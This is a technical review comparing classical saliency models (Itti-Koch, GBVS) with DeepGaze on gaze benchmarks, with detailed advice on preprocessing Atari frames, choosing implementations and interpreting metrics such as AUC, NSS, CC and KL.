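In *A Benchmark of Computational Models of Saliency to Predict Human Fixations* (2012), Judd, Durand and Torralba tested ten models on 300 photographs and singled out GBVS and a model of their own. Their test grew into the *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*, now run by Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues, who keep the recorded gaze data private and score submitted models on three sets of images. For MIT300, the original set, 39 people viewed each image for three seconds. CAT2000 includes cartoons and fractals as well as photographs, and COCO-Freeview shows everyday scenes.

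The table gives AUC from the benchmark's *Leaderboard MIT300*, *results CAT2000* and *results COCO Freeview*. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) is the source of the newest model's figures on CAT2000 and COCO Freeview. The "centre bias" row is a map of where people looked in other images, so it does not depend on the image being scored. The "other viewers" row shows how well the rest of the viewers predict one person's gaze.

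| Map | MIT300 | CAT2000 | COCO-Freeview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itti-Koch, SaliencyToolbox version | 0.543 | – | – |
| Itti-Koch, GBVS toolbox version | 0.781 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| GBVS | 0.806 | 0.798 | 0.800 |
| Centre bias | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.801 |
| DeepGaze IIE | 0.883 | 0.869 | 0.883 |
| DeepGaze MSDB | 0.894 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Other viewers | 0.898 | 0.884 | 0.883 |

On all three datasets, Itti-Koch scores lower than the centre-bias map, a blob in the middle of the screen. GBVS scores slightly higher than the centre-bias map on MIT300, about the same on COCO-Freeview and clearly lower on CAT2000. Showing that a learned map beats GBVS on AUC therefore does not show that it beats the centre-bias map.

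Both classical models contain information that a centre map lacks, since they score above chance on every set on shuffled AUC, a variant that corrects for centre bias. The better Itti-Koch version scores slightly higher than GBVS on each set (0.632 to 0.630, 0.595 to 0.586 and 0.608 to 0.602). Most of GBVS's lead over Itti-Koch on ordinary AUC therefore seems to come from its preference for the centre, which is consistent with what Harel and colleagues found when they gave the 1998 method the same preference.

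The DeepGaze models predict where people look in photographs. They use the internal features of large networks trained to recognise images, and a small additional network is trained to convert those features into a probability of fixation at each pixel. They also include a centre bias estimated from gaze. DeepGaze IIE (2021) combines several recognition networks. DeepGaze MSDB, from *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, reads each image at ten sizes and adjusts fewer than 20 parameters to each dataset, including the strength of the centre bias and the spread of fixations. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026) extends the series to scanpaths, the order of a viewer's fixations.

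DeepGaze MSDB scores higher than the other viewers on two of the three sets, even though their score is supposed to be a ceiling. In *Raising the Ceiling*, Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026) trace this to how researchers turn a few people's fixations into a map. The usual method blurs every fixation by the same amount, which smears tight clusters and leaves gaps where fixations are sparse. Adapting the blur to each image and mixing in a centre bias and DeepGaze's own predictions raised the estimated ceiling by up to two percentage points of AUC. DeepGaze therefore still has room to improve, and GBVS is further from human consistency than the table shows.

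DeepGaze may outperform GBVS because it learns from gaze, because it uses features of objects, or both. *Understanding Low- and High-Level Contributions to Fixation Prediction* (2017), by Kümmerer, Wallis and colleagues, helps separate these effects. They trained a model called ICF on gaze but gave it only local brightness, colour and contrast at five scales. On MIT300, ICF scores 0.833, compared with 0.806 for GBVS and 0.873 for DeepGaze II, their model with object features. Learning from gaze thus accounts for perhaps 0.03 of the difference and object features for about 0.04, although the models differ in other ways too.

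Schütt, Rothkegel and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling bottom-up vs. top-down and low-level vs. high-level influences*, made the comparison fairer to the classical models by fitting the same kind of blur, contrast adjustment and centre bias to each one. Their 105 participants looked at 90 photographs for ten seconds each, trying to remember them. With these adjustments, Itti-Koch and GBVS both predicted fixations better than a centre bias alone. DeepGaze II was still better than both by about 0.3 bits per fixation, meaning it gave the places people looked at about 1.2 times as much probability. The photographs contained no prominent people or text, which DeepGaze is good at finding, so its lead might be larger on photographs that do.

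Schütt and colleagues also found that the classical models' maps resemble one another more than they resemble DeepGaze's, so beating both Itti-Koch and GBVS should not count as two independent successes. When people searched for a target, the task largely determined where they looked. Schütt and colleagues conclude that simple image features matter mainly for the first eye movement after a picture appears. Game playing is very different from the conditions that suit these models, because players have a task throughout and rarely see a completely new picture.

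A learned model fitted to photographs can also fail on unfamiliar images. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* reports that EML-NET, a deep network, scores 0.766 on CAT2000, against 0.802 for GBVS. Image size was part of the problem, because EML-NET reaches 0.831 on the benchmark's test images when they are shrunk to a size that suits the network. GBVS is not trained on images, which is one reason to keep it as a baseline for game frames even though other models predict gaze on photographs better.

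Researchers in 2026 still use both classical models to represent what image contrast alone can predict. In *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026) asked which object matters most to understanding a scene. They erased one object at a time from 307 photographs and measured how much people's descriptions changed. GBVS gave its highest score to the most important object in 39 per cent of scenes and DeepGaze IIE in 46 per cent, while Itti-Koch was close to chance. Two groups of people agreed with each other in 73 per cent of scenes. The researchers' own method, which has a language model describe the edited scenes, reached 63 per cent without training on gaze.

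Wen and colleagues also compared 18 pairs of images that look alike but mean different things, for instance because one person's posture has changed. The median correlation between the maps for the two images in a pair was 0.25 for human gaze, 0.78 for Itti-Koch, 0.90 for GBVS and 0.95 for DeepGaze. DeepGaze was trained on gaze data but was no more sensitive to the change in meaning than the other two models.

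The study closest to work on game-playing agents is by Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Look Where We Look*. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning to choose where to look in a scene. The agent saw detail only around the points it had chosen, and its reward was higher the more its description of the scene resembled one made from the fully sharp image. It never saw human gaze. The researchers then compared its choices with the first four fixations of 50 people viewing 147 images:

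| Map | AUC | CC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGaze | 0.931 | 0.628 |
| Agent trained to understand scenes | 0.905 | 0.372 |
| GBVS | 0.845 | 0.238 |
| Agent trained to identify the smallest object | 0.809 | 0.183 |
| Itti-Koch | 0.533 | 0.060 |

CC is the correlation between a map and the gaze map. The agent trained to understand scenes did better than GBVS on both measures, but the one trained to identify the smallest object did worse on both, so learning a visual task doesn't by itself make a map match human gaze better than a contrast-based map does. Murlidaran and colleagues had chosen images in which the most conspicuous region was at least two degrees from the most important one. This was a reasonable way to separate the effects of conspicuousness and importance, but it put the contrast models at a disadvantage.

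Itti-Koch's AUC of 0.533 is barely above chance, probably largely because of the software. Murlidaran and colleagues computed their maps with pysaliency, the code library that also produced the benchmark's 0.543 for the SaliencyToolbox version of Itti-Koch. The version in the GBVS toolbox scores 0.781 on the same COCO-Freeview benchmark images, and Schütt and colleagues also found it "decisively better". *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* reports only 0.702 for that version on a different set of COCO-Freeview images, although its score for the GBVS model, 0.796, is close to the benchmark's 0.800.

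## Preparing game frames and choosing an implementation

Itti and colleagues usually ran their model on images of 640 by 480 pixels. A raw Atari frame is 160 by 210 pixels, an agent typically receives a greyscale 84 by 84 version of it, and a player sees a large colour picture. A classical saliency model produces a different map for each of these versions of the same moment of play.

If a classical saliency map is compared with a learned map as a predictor of a player's gaze, it should be computed from the picture the player saw. If it serves as a control for an agent's map, it should be computed from the frames the agent received, because an agent can't respond to contrast that preprocessing has removed. A study that makes both comparisons needs a classical map from each input.

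### Frame size

The Itti-Koch pyramid halves the image eight times, which would shrink a raw Atari frame to 0.6 by 0.8 of a pixel and an 84 by 84 frame to a third of a pixel on each side. *pySaliencyMap* (Kimura, 2020), a Python program that computes Itti-Koch maps, avoids this by rounding up, so every level is at least one pixel wide and high. An 84 by 84 frame shrinks to a single pixel at scale 7 and stays there at scale 8, so the scale pairs 4–7 and 4–8 give identical feature maps.

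The program fails on raw Atari frames because of how it implements the normalisation operator N. It cuts each feature map into 16 by 16 pixel blocks and averages the highest values in the blocks. At scale 4, a raw Atari frame is only 10 by 14 pixels, which is too small for one block, so the program divides by zero. The same happens with any frame less than 257 pixels wide or high. Guo and colleagues used this program on Atari games "without modification except image dimensions". They presumably enlarged their frames, but they don't give the size.

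Enlarging a frame adds no detail, but it changes which objects the model responds to. Suppose the ball in the imagined Breakout frame is 2 pixels wide and 4 high. In the raw frame, one pixel at scale 2 averages about 16 original pixels, and the ball fills at most half of them. At scale 4, the ball fills only about 3 per cent of the area that one pixel averages. Making the frame 8 times as wide and 4 times as high turns the ball into a 16 by 16 square, which is large enough to fill a whole pixel even at scale 4, so it registers strongly at all three centre scales.

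Enlarging the frame also shrinks the surround relative to the game. At scale 8, a surround pixel covers more than the whole raw frame, but only 32 by 64 game pixels of the enlarged frame. Large objects therefore tend to register at their borders, and the map gives more weight to small objects.

The other remedy is to keep the frame small and use finer scales. Itti's *JeVoisBase* (2016), a later C++ version of the model, lets the user set the finest centre scale. VOCUS2 (Frintrop and colleagues, 2015), a descendant of the Itti-Koch model, uses two pyramids so that the user can choose any ratio of centre to surround. Both options suit small objects, but comparing an agent with VOCUS2 doesn't show how it compares with the 1998 model.

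GBVS shrinks its feature maps to a small grid whatever the frame size. Harel and colleagues used a grid with 37 cells along the longer side, so each cell would cover nearly 6 pixels of a raw frame. Enlarging the frame does little to help GBVS detect the ball unless the user also makes the grid finer, which sharply increases the computation required.

### The stretched display

In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang and colleagues showed the games at 1280 by 840 pixels, which stretches a raw frame 8 times horizontally and 4 times vertically. Each game pixel therefore looked about twice as wide as it was high. A line at 45 degrees in the raw frame appeared at about 27 degrees on the screen, so the Itti-Koch orientation filters pick out different edges in the raw and displayed frames.

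The stretch also affects the gaze map. The screen covered 44.6 by 28.5 degrees of the visual field, so the usual one-degree blur equals 3.6 raw pixels horizontally and 7.4 vertically, and a circular blur in raw coordinates would have the wrong shape.

For comparisons with this dataset, the natural choice is to compute the classical map at 1280 by 840. When the map serves as a control for the agent, the frame should go through the agent's own preprocessing before being enlarged, so that the map doesn't use detail the agent never received. Enlarging the frame by repeating each pixel keeps the hard edges of the game's graphics, while bilinear interpolation softens them and weakens the response at fine scales.

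### Colour

Greyscale input leaves no signal in the colour channels. It can also hide objects completely, since a red enemy and a green background may convert to the same grey. The agent could not see such an enemy, although a player watching in colour would notice it at once. A saliency map computed from colour frames is therefore suitable for predicting the player's gaze, but not as a control for the agent.

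Software may not warn the user that colour is missing. pySaliencyMap takes three colour channels, and if all three contain the same grey image, it returns an ordinary-looking map based on brightness and orientation. The channels must be in the order blue, green, red. Atari emulators commonly supply red first, so red and blue are swapped unless the channels are reordered.

Even with correct input, pySaliencyMap handles colour differently from the 1998 model. Its two colour values are

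RG = (R − G)/max(R, G, B)

BY = (B − min(R, G))/max(R, G, B)

and it replaces negative results with zero. Red gets a positive RG and blue a positive BY, but pure green and pure yellow get zero for both, the same as grey. The yellow chicken that the player steers across a grey road in Freeway is therefore invisible to the colour channels, although it can still stand out by brightness. The program also omits the 1998 rule that sets colour to zero in dark areas, so a nearly black red counts as much as a bright one.

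### Counters, flickering sprites and motion

Score and life counters are small, bright and isolated, so classical models tend to mark them as salient, much as the extended Itti-Koch model marked health indicators in console games. Removing the counters makes the baseline stronger if players seldom look at them. But they were on the player's screen, and they may matter to the agent. Guo and colleagues gave their agents the whole frame, and some agents trained to weigh distant rewards heavily attended to the counters. A control map should therefore keep whatever the agent's input kept. For gaze, scoring the map both with and without the counters would show how much of a poor result comes from them.

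Covering the digits before computing the map changes how N weights every feature map, and so changes saliency elsewhere on the screen, whereas covering them afterwards removes only their own saliency. A black patch also creates new edges unless the background is black.

Some Atari games draw certain objects only on every second frame, because the console can't display them all at once. A classical map of a single frame misses the absent objects. In a flicker channel, a stationary object that blinks registers as a large change on every frame. Many agents' preprocessing takes the brighter value of each pixel from two successive frames, which restores the missing objects but leaves a double image of anything that moves. The same step suits a control map, but it suits a gaze map less well if the player studied single frozen frames, as the players in *Atari-HEAD* often did.

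Those pauses also weaken the case for motion channels, which fit continuous play better. A player could look at a still screen for a second or more, while flicker and motion channels describe only the moment when the frame changed. A single frame doesn't show the direction of movement, but *AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) and Guo and colleagues' study both use a separate optical-flow map for that, and a saliency map that includes motion would partly duplicate it.

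Users of pySaliencyMap can easily include motion by accident. The program stores each frame it processes and computes optical flow from it to the next. Guo and colleagues sampled 100 frames from a game for their main comparison. If one instance of the program processed them all, its motion channel compared frames that could be seconds apart. Starting a new instance for each frame leaves the motion channel empty.

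### Three implementations

Walther's SaliencyToolbox implements the Itti-Koch model in MATLAB. Its manual recommends Itti's C++ toolkit when speed or a wide range of features matters. Harel's *Graph-Based Visual Saliency (MATLAB source code)* computes a GBVS map by default, or an Itti-Koch map if the user changes one setting.

Harel adapted part of this code from the SaliencyToolbox, yet the two Itti-Koch versions perform very differently. Their AUCs are 0.543 and 0.781. On MIT300 in the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark, their correlations with gaze are 0.13 and 0.43, and their NSS scores are 0.41 and 1.11. NSS is the map's average value at the points people looked at, in standard deviations above the map's mean. Centre bias can't fully explain the difference, since shuffled AUC, which corrects for it, also differs (0.536 against 0.632).

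A map that is zero almost everywhere except for a few well-placed peaks could explain an AUC close to chance and an NSS clearly above chance, because AUC can't rank locations that share the same value. Whatever the cause, the SaliencyToolbox version is a much easier baseline for a learned map to beat. The benchmark took its maps for Harel's version from *SMILER* (Wloka, Kunić and colleagues, 2018), a library for running many saliency models.

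By default, Harel's toolbox uses colour, intensity and orientation channels. To use flicker or motion, the user has to select those channels and pass information from each frame to the next. The `cyclic_type` setting determines how GBVS measures distance. According to the readme, the default is cyclic, which makes opposite edges of the map neighbours, and only the non-cyclic option produces a centre bias. In Breakout, the cyclic setting would place the score at the top of the frame close to the paddle at the bottom. GBVS owes much of its success on photographs to centre bias, so anyone who reports a GBVS result needs to state this setting. The date of the toolbox copy is also worth recording, because the readme's revision history ends in 2008, while *超级棒的 图像显著性 计算 matlab 源代码* (2011), a copy of Harel's download page, gives March 2011 as the last update.

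pySaliencyMap has no entry on the MIT300 leaderboard, and it departs furthest from the 1998 description. The largest difference is in N. The 1998 operator averages a map's other peaks and ignores flat areas. Kimura's code averages over all blocks, including empty ones, so a repeated object loses little. At 1280 by 840, a scale-3 map contains 54 complete blocks that the code uses. Eight identical enemies in eight of these blocks would keep (1 − 8/54)², or 73 per cent, of their height, and a single bonus capsule would keep 96 per cent. The 1998 operator would almost erase the enemies.

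On smaller frames, the result depends on where an object is. If a raw frame is doubled to 320 by 420, the scale-4 maps have room for only one block, in the top left. When a map's highest point falls inside that block, the average is 1 and the multiplier is (1 − 1)² = 0, so the whole map becomes zero, but it would stay nonzero if the same object were at the lower right. This alone is a good reason to enlarge frames well beyond the minimum the program accepts.

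The channel weights are also misleading. They are 0.30 for intensity, 0.30 for colour and 0.20 each for orientation and motion, but the code omits the 1998 model's final normalisation, which rescales each channel's total before adding it to the others. Colour adds up twelve normalised maps, intensity six, and orientation four (one for each angle), so they can contribute at most 3.6, 1.8 and 0.8 respectively. The orientation channel also responds to plain brightness, because the weights in each of its filters sum to about 1.5 instead of zero. A bright patch therefore registers at all four angles.

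Harel's code is the better choice for predicting gaze because it offers both models and a stronger Itti-Koch baseline. pySaliencyMap is useful mainly for repeating Guo and colleagues' comparison. Most of these problems will show up when either program is run on a few artificial frames: a yellow square on grey, a row of identical squares with one odd one, and a single square that moves from corner to corner.

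### What the Atari studies used

Four studies have compared classical saliency maps with gaze, clicks or agents' maps in Atari games, but none gives enough detail to reproduce its maps.

| Study | Model and software | Features named | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousavi and colleagues | Itti-Koch and GBVS, Harel's code | Colour, intensity, orientation, flicker, motion | Frame size, toolbox settings |
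| *AGIL* | Itti-Koch, software not named | None for the baseline itself | Frame size, colour or grey, channels |
| *Atari-HEAD* | Itti-Koch, software not named | Orientation and intensity | Frame size, weights |
| Guo and colleagues | Itti-Koch, pySaliencyMap | Colour, orientation, intensity | Frame size, colour or grey, use of motion |

Some of the details the studies give are hard to reconcile. Guo and colleagues describe their three features as equally weighted, which doesn't match the defaults of a program they say they left unmodified. Mousavi and colleagues list flicker and four directions of motion, which Harel's code doesn't compute by default. They may have switched these on, or described the general model but run the default settings. *Atari-HEAD* leaves colour out of its saliency tool, though its players saw colour and its published frames include it.

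### What to report

To let another person reproduce a classical map, a study should state:

- which frames it used, how far apart they were, and whether it merged successive frames to deal with flickering objects;
- the size and proportions of the image that went into the model, and every resizing step in order, with the interpolation method;
- whether the image was in colour or grey, and how the conversion worked;
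- whether it kept, covered or cropped the counters, and whether it did so before or after computing the map;
- the software, its version or date, and any changes to the code;
- the channels, their weights and the pyramid scales, and for GBVS also the grid size, both values of σ and the distance rule;
- for flicker or motion, which earlier frame the program compared and when it cleared its memory;
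- any smoothing or rescaling of the finished map, and the resolution at which the study scored it;
- one example frame with its finished map, as a file of numbers that others can check their own output against.

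## Scoring a map against human gaze

A saliency map gives every pixel a value, while an eye tracker records only a few points, so comparing them requires a metric that reduces both to one number. Researchers use many such metrics, which often rank the same two maps differently. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, traced these differences by running eight metrics on the same maps and gaze recordings. The main Atari results use four of the eight: AUC, NSS, CC and KL.

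### From gaze points to a gaze map

CC and KL compare one map with another, so they need the blurred gaze map Q rather than the raw points. Before rescaling to make the map sum to 1, its value at pixel i is a sum over the gaze points k:

Q_i ∝ Σ_k exp(−d_ik²/2σ²)

Here d_ik is the distance from the pixel to the gaze point, and σ is the usual one degree of visual angle. Bylinskii and colleagues explain that one degree is roughly the size of the fovea and allows for error in the eye tracker. In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang and colleagues measured an average error of 0.40 degrees at the end of each trial. On an 84 by 84 grid over their 44.6 by 28.5 degree screen, one degree is 1.9 cells across and 2.9 cells down.

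AUC and NSS can use the raw gaze points, which avoids having to choose a blur. The blur affects CC and KL because a map that highlights the right place still scores worse if its spot is wider or narrower than the gaze map's.

### Four metrics on one small grid

Suppose we divide the imagined Breakout frame into nine cells. The player looks at the ball, which is in the left cell of the middle row. Each cell below shows the saliency map's value followed by the gaze map's, both in per cent.

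| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 20 / 15 | 25 / 5 | 20 / 0 |
| Middle | 15 / 45 | 3 / 15 | 3 / 0 |
| Bottom | 2 / 15 | 2 / 5 | 10 / 0 |

AUC treats the saliency map as a test for whether someone looked at a pixel. Every pixel above some threshold counts as a "yes", which catches a share of the fixations and wrongly includes a share of the other pixels. Plotting the first share against the second for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and AUC is the area under it. The same number comes from comparing each of the N looked-at pixels f with each of the M other pixels o:

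AUC = (1/NM) Σ_f Σ_o ([P_f > P_o] + ½[P_f = P_o])

where P is the saliency map and a bracket is 1 if its contents are true and 0 otherwise. The ball's cell has a value of 15, which is higher than five of the other eight cells, so AUC is 5/8 = 0.625.

With μ and s for the saliency map's mean and standard deviation, NSS is:

NSS = (1/N) Σ_f (P_f − μ)/s

The mean is 11.1 and the standard deviation is 8.6, so NSS is (15 − 11.1)/8.6 = 0.45.

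CC is the covariance of the two maps divided by the product of their standard deviations:

CC = cov(P, Q)/(s_P s_Q)

This is 8.2/(8.6 × 13.5) = 0.07, which is low because the saliency map puts most of its weight in the top row, where the player hardly looks.

KL adds up, over all cells, how much too little the saliency map gave to places where gaze fell:

KL(P, Q) = Σ_i Q_i log(ε + Q_i/(ε + P_i))

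The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. With natural logarithms, the ball's cell contributes 0.45 × log(45/15) = 0.49, and the total KL is 0.96. A blank map, with one-ninth in every cell, has a KL of 0.68, and lower is better. The saliency map scores better than the blank map on AUC, NSS and CC. It scores worse on KL because 35 per cent of the gaze map lies in three cells that together hold only 7 per cent of the saliency map.

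### What each metric rewards and penalises

AUC depends only on the order of the values, so squaring every value in the grid would leave it at 0.625. Bylinskii and colleagues show that the map's peaks largely determine the score and that faint saliency in places nobody looked at lowers it only slightly. This makes a high AUC fairly easy to get on a game screen. A map that always ranks the gaze point in the top tenth of the screen scores at least about 0.9, even if that tenth also includes several wrong objects.

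Ties can distort AUC, and flat black game frames produce many of them. The implementation that Bylinskii and colleagues prefer breaks ties by adding a tiny random value to each pixel. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) argues that this may disturb the map's ranking, and proposes a very wide blur instead. On a game frame, such a blur would also change the map by making the empty space around an object more salient than empty space elsewhere.

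NSS does depend on the size of the map's values, so strong peaks in the wrong places lower it. Its scale depends on how concentrated the gaze is. Bylinskii and colleagues put the human limit at 3.29 for the photographs in MIT300. On the Atari screen, a map identical to the gaze map of a single fixation would score about 20 at the gaze point. The formula in *Atari-HEAD* also allows NSS to be averaged over the blurred gaze map, which would give about 10. An NSS of 3 is therefore close to the limit on MIT300 but far below it on Atari.

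CC penalises false peaks and missed gaze equally. It is nearly the same measure as NSS, because NSS averaged over a gaze map equals CC times a constant that depends only on that map. If a study reports a win on both, the two wins are not independent results.

KL is most sensitive to missed gaze. Bylinskii and colleagues started with perfect maps, copied from the gaze maps themselves, and set a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero. AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.85. KL rose from 0 to 2.55, which is worse than the 2.09 of a blank map. The small grid shows the same effect if its four lowest cells are set to zero:

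| Map | AUC | NSS | CC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map as above | 0.625 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Four lowest cells set to zero | 0.625 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 7.64 |
| The same, mixed with 10 per cent of a blank map | 0.625 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| Blank map | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

Removing the faint values improves NSS and CC slightly and makes KL eight times worse. The KL score of 7.64 uses the Atari papers' ε of 10⁻¹⁰. With the ε of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ that Bylinskii and colleagues use, the same map would score 12.2, so KL scores for sparse maps depend partly on the choice of ε.

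KL treats a zero in a map as a prediction that nobody could look there, but a zero in an Itti-Koch map only means that the place doesn't stand out. Bylinskii and colleagues therefore recommend NSS or CC for maps that weren't designed as probabilities, and KL or information gain for maps that are probabilities. Borji (2018), in *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era*, reports a plan to rank models on the MIT benchmark by NSS instead of AUC.

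*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) argues that no single map can do well on every metric. It converts each model's output into a probability of fixation and derives from that the best map for each metric. Maps derived from different models for one metric looked more alike than maps derived from one model for different metrics. In the Atari comparisons, the gaze networks were trained with KL as their loss function and the Itti-Koch map was not tuned for it, so a large gap in KL between them partly reflects that difference. Fitting a blur and a floor to the Itti-Koch map on separate training frames would make the comparison fairer.

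### Shuffled AUC and information gain

Human gaze has a centre bias, so a map can score well just by favouring the middle, as GBVS does. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* found rank correlations between saliency and distance from the centre of −0.78 to −0.86 for GBVS, compared with −0.43 to −0.50 for Itti-Koch. The photographs could account for some of that, but both models were run on the same ones.

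Ordinary AUC compares looked-at pixels with the rest of the image, while shuffled AUC compares them with places where people looked in other images. A map that only marks the centre scores about 0.5 on shuffled AUC, because the comparison points are mostly central too. In the Breakout grid, suppose that on four other frames the player looked at the top left, the top middle, the ball's present cell and the centre, where the map's values are 20, 25, 15 and 3. The ball's value of 15 is lower than two of these, equal to one and higher than one. A tie counts as half, so shuffled AUC is 1.5/4 = 0.375. The map scored above chance on ordinary AUC because it gave low values to cells where the player seldom looks.

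The correction gives a map no credit for marking the middle, even when gaze really is there. In a driving game where the player nearly always watches the same stretch of road, even an excellent map could score close to 0.5. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* offers a variant that selects comparison points to discount centre bias without discounting correct predictions. Gaze is nearly the same in neighbouring frames of a game, so the comparison points should at least come from a different part of the recording.

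Information gain keeps the bias and asks how much a map adds to it. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014), in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, proposed it because the field had accumulated a dozen metrics without agreeing on what a saliency map meant. Their later paper, *Information-theoretic model comparison unifies saliency metrics*, gives those differing definitions as the main reason why the metrics disagree. The formula compares the map P with a baseline map B at the N fixations:

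IG = (1/N) Σ_f [log₂ P_f − log₂ B_f]

The result is in bits per fixation, and each bit doubles the average probability the map gives to the places where the player looked. In the grid, the map gives the ball's cell a probability of 0.15 and a blank map gives it 0.11, so the gain is 0.43 bits. If the player's average gaze map gives that cell 0.30, the gain over that baseline is −1 bit.

Information gain is roughly the baseline's KL minus the map's KL, converted from natural logarithms to bits. Like KL, it heavily penalizes a map for assigning zero probability to places people looked. A score of zero is easy to interpret because it means the map predicts gaze no better than the baseline.

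### How the edge of the image can raise a score

A filter that reaches past the edge of an image has to use made-up values there, so its output near the edge is unreliable. Many programs set that output to zero, which can change which model scores higher. Zhang, Tong and Cottrell (2009), in *SUNDAy*, tested a video version of their saliency model, SUN, on recordings of people watching 50 clips. SUN had an AUC of 0.626, and a rival model based on surprise had 0.647. Setting an 8-pixel border of SUN's map to zero raised its AUC to 0.660, above the rival, without changing the model's account of attention. People rarely looked at the border, so zeroing it lowered the values at the comparison points and left those at the fixations almost unchanged.

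A Gaussian in the middle of the screen, fitted to gaze on a different set of images, scored 0.764 and beat both models. When Zhang, Tong and Cottrell then took their comparison points from other frames of the same video, the Gaussian dropped to 0.5 and the two models scored about the same, at 0.581 and 0.582. They also report a "KL" that compares the saliency values at fixations with those at the comparison points. Higher is better on this measure, which is different from the KL defined above.

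The effect could be larger on small game frames. An 8-cell border covers 34 per cent of an 84 by 84 grid. If the player never looked there, a map of random numbers with that border set to zero would have an AUC of about 0.67. Blanking the score display after computing the map has the same effect over a smaller area. *Visual Saliency Prediction and Evaluation across Different Perceptual Tasks* describes a simple way to find such biases by putting a model's maps on a common scale and looking at their pattern across many images. A dark frame around the average map suggests a border bias.

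### Reference points for a score

An AUC of 0.78 or a KL of 4 means little until other maps have been scored on the same frames. Bylinskii and colleagues scored several that ignore the image or come straight from people, using MIT300:

| Map | AUC | Shuffled AUC | NSS | CC | KL | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.09 | −1.24 |
| Centred Gaussian | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0 |
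| Gaze map from another image | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 6.12 | −6.90 |
| One viewer's gaze map | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.65 | 0.53 | 6.19 | −8.49 |
| Estimated human limit | 0.92 | 0.81 | 3.29 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.50 |

Comparing a map's score with that of the blank map shows whether it predicts gaze better than chance. This comparison is most useful for KL, whose chance level changes with the dataset. Comparing it with the centred Gaussian shows how much of the score comes from people's general habit of looking at the middle.

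In a game, the average gaze map is usually a better test than the Gaussian, because the screen layout may keep the player's eyes away from the middle. Zhang and colleagues warn that adjacent frames in *Atari-HEAD* are highly correlated and advise splitting the data before shuffling it, so the average should come from trials other than those being scored. It should also cover many frames, because a gaze map from one other image is sparse, and its KL in the table is almost three times the blank map's.

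One viewer's gaze map does just as badly on KL, although it beats the centred Gaussian on AUC, NSS and CC. It has too many zeros to be a good probability map for other people's gaze.

How well a map can be expected to score depends on how closely people's gaze agrees. Bylinskii and colleagues used the gaze of n viewers to predict that of n others, raised n from 1 to 19, and extrapolated the scores to infinitely many viewers. *DeepGaze II* (2016) instead predicts each person's gaze from everyone else's, calls the result the gold standard, and reports a model's information gain as a share of the gold standard's. On this scale, *Deep Gaze I* (2014) reached 56 per cent of the possible gain over a centre bias, compared with 34 per cent for the best earlier model.

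Neither method works directly on *Atari-HEAD*, because each recorded frame was seen by only one player. The nearest substitute is in *AGIL*, which trained a gaze network on one player and tested it on another. The average CC was 0.387, compared with 0.478 on new play by the same person. The largest drop was 0.419, for one pair of players in Breakout. Players evidently differ, but 0.387 is not a ceiling, because each network was trained on only 15 minutes of gaze and its own errors lower the figure.

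### The blank map on an Atari screen

Neither *Atari-HEAD* nor *AGIL* gives a score that it identifies as a blank map's, but a short calculation provides an estimate. A blank map gives each of the n cells a probability of 1/n, and ignoring the negligible ε, the KL formula becomes

KL = log n − H(Q)

where H(Q) = −Σ Q_i log Q_i is the entropy of the gaze map, a measure of how spread out it is. For an 84 by 84 grid, log n is log 7,056 = 8.86. One fixation blurred by one degree is a Gaussian with standard deviations of 1.88 and 2.95 cells, so its entropy is about log(2πe × 1.88 × 2.95) = 4.55. The blank map's KL is therefore about 4.3.

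The grid size cancels out as long as the cells are small compared with the blur. The blurred fixation has the same entropy as a uniform patch of 17 square degrees, and the screen covers 1,271 square degrees. The ratio is about 74, and log 74 is again 4.3. The figure would be about 3.6 for a frame with two widely separated fixations, and about 5.0 for a fixation at the edge of the screen, where half of the blur is cut off.

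*Atari-HEAD* and *AGIL* report a much higher KL for "random prediction", 6.100 and 6.159 respectively, but neither describes how it built the random map. An uninformative map beats these figures by about 1.8, so beating them does not show that a model predicts gaze.

The *Atari-HEAD* results confirm that 6.1 can't be a blank map's score on the same scale as the rest. A map with a negative NSS gives the places people looked at less than its average value. Since the average of a set of numbers' logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the numbers' average, such a map can't have a lower KL than a blank map on the same frame. Yet in Alien the Itti-Koch map has an average NSS of −0.442 and a KL of 4.714, well below 6.1. Averaging over frames could allow small exceptions, but not plausibly one this large, and 12 other games show the same combination.

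A difference of units would explain the figure. The estimate of 4.31 uses natural logarithms and equals 6.22 in bits. Gaze that moves slightly during a frame would lower it towards 6.1. The random score may therefore be a blank map's KL in bits, printed beside model scores in nats. Other constructions fit less well, since a map of uniform random numbers would score about 4.6 and a single blurred spot at a random place would score more than 15. Whatever the explanation, anyone using these tables should compare a model's KL with about 4.3 or, preferably, with the score of a blank map on the actual test frames.

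A sparse map can score above chance on AUC and still have a worse KL than a blank map. An optical-flow map, for example, is close to zero wherever nothing moved, which is most of the screen in many games. Across the 20 games of *Atari-HEAD*, its AUC is between 0.61 and 0.77, clearly above chance, but its KL is between 8 and 14, far worse than a blank map's. A simple hypothetical case gives similar numbers. Suppose a map marks a tenth of the screen evenly and puts zero everywhere else, and the player looks inside the marked area half of the time. The map's AUC is 0.70 and its KL is about 10.2. If the map instead puts half of its total in the marked area and spreads the other half over the rest of the screen, its AUC is still 0.70, but its KL is 3.8, better than the blank map's.

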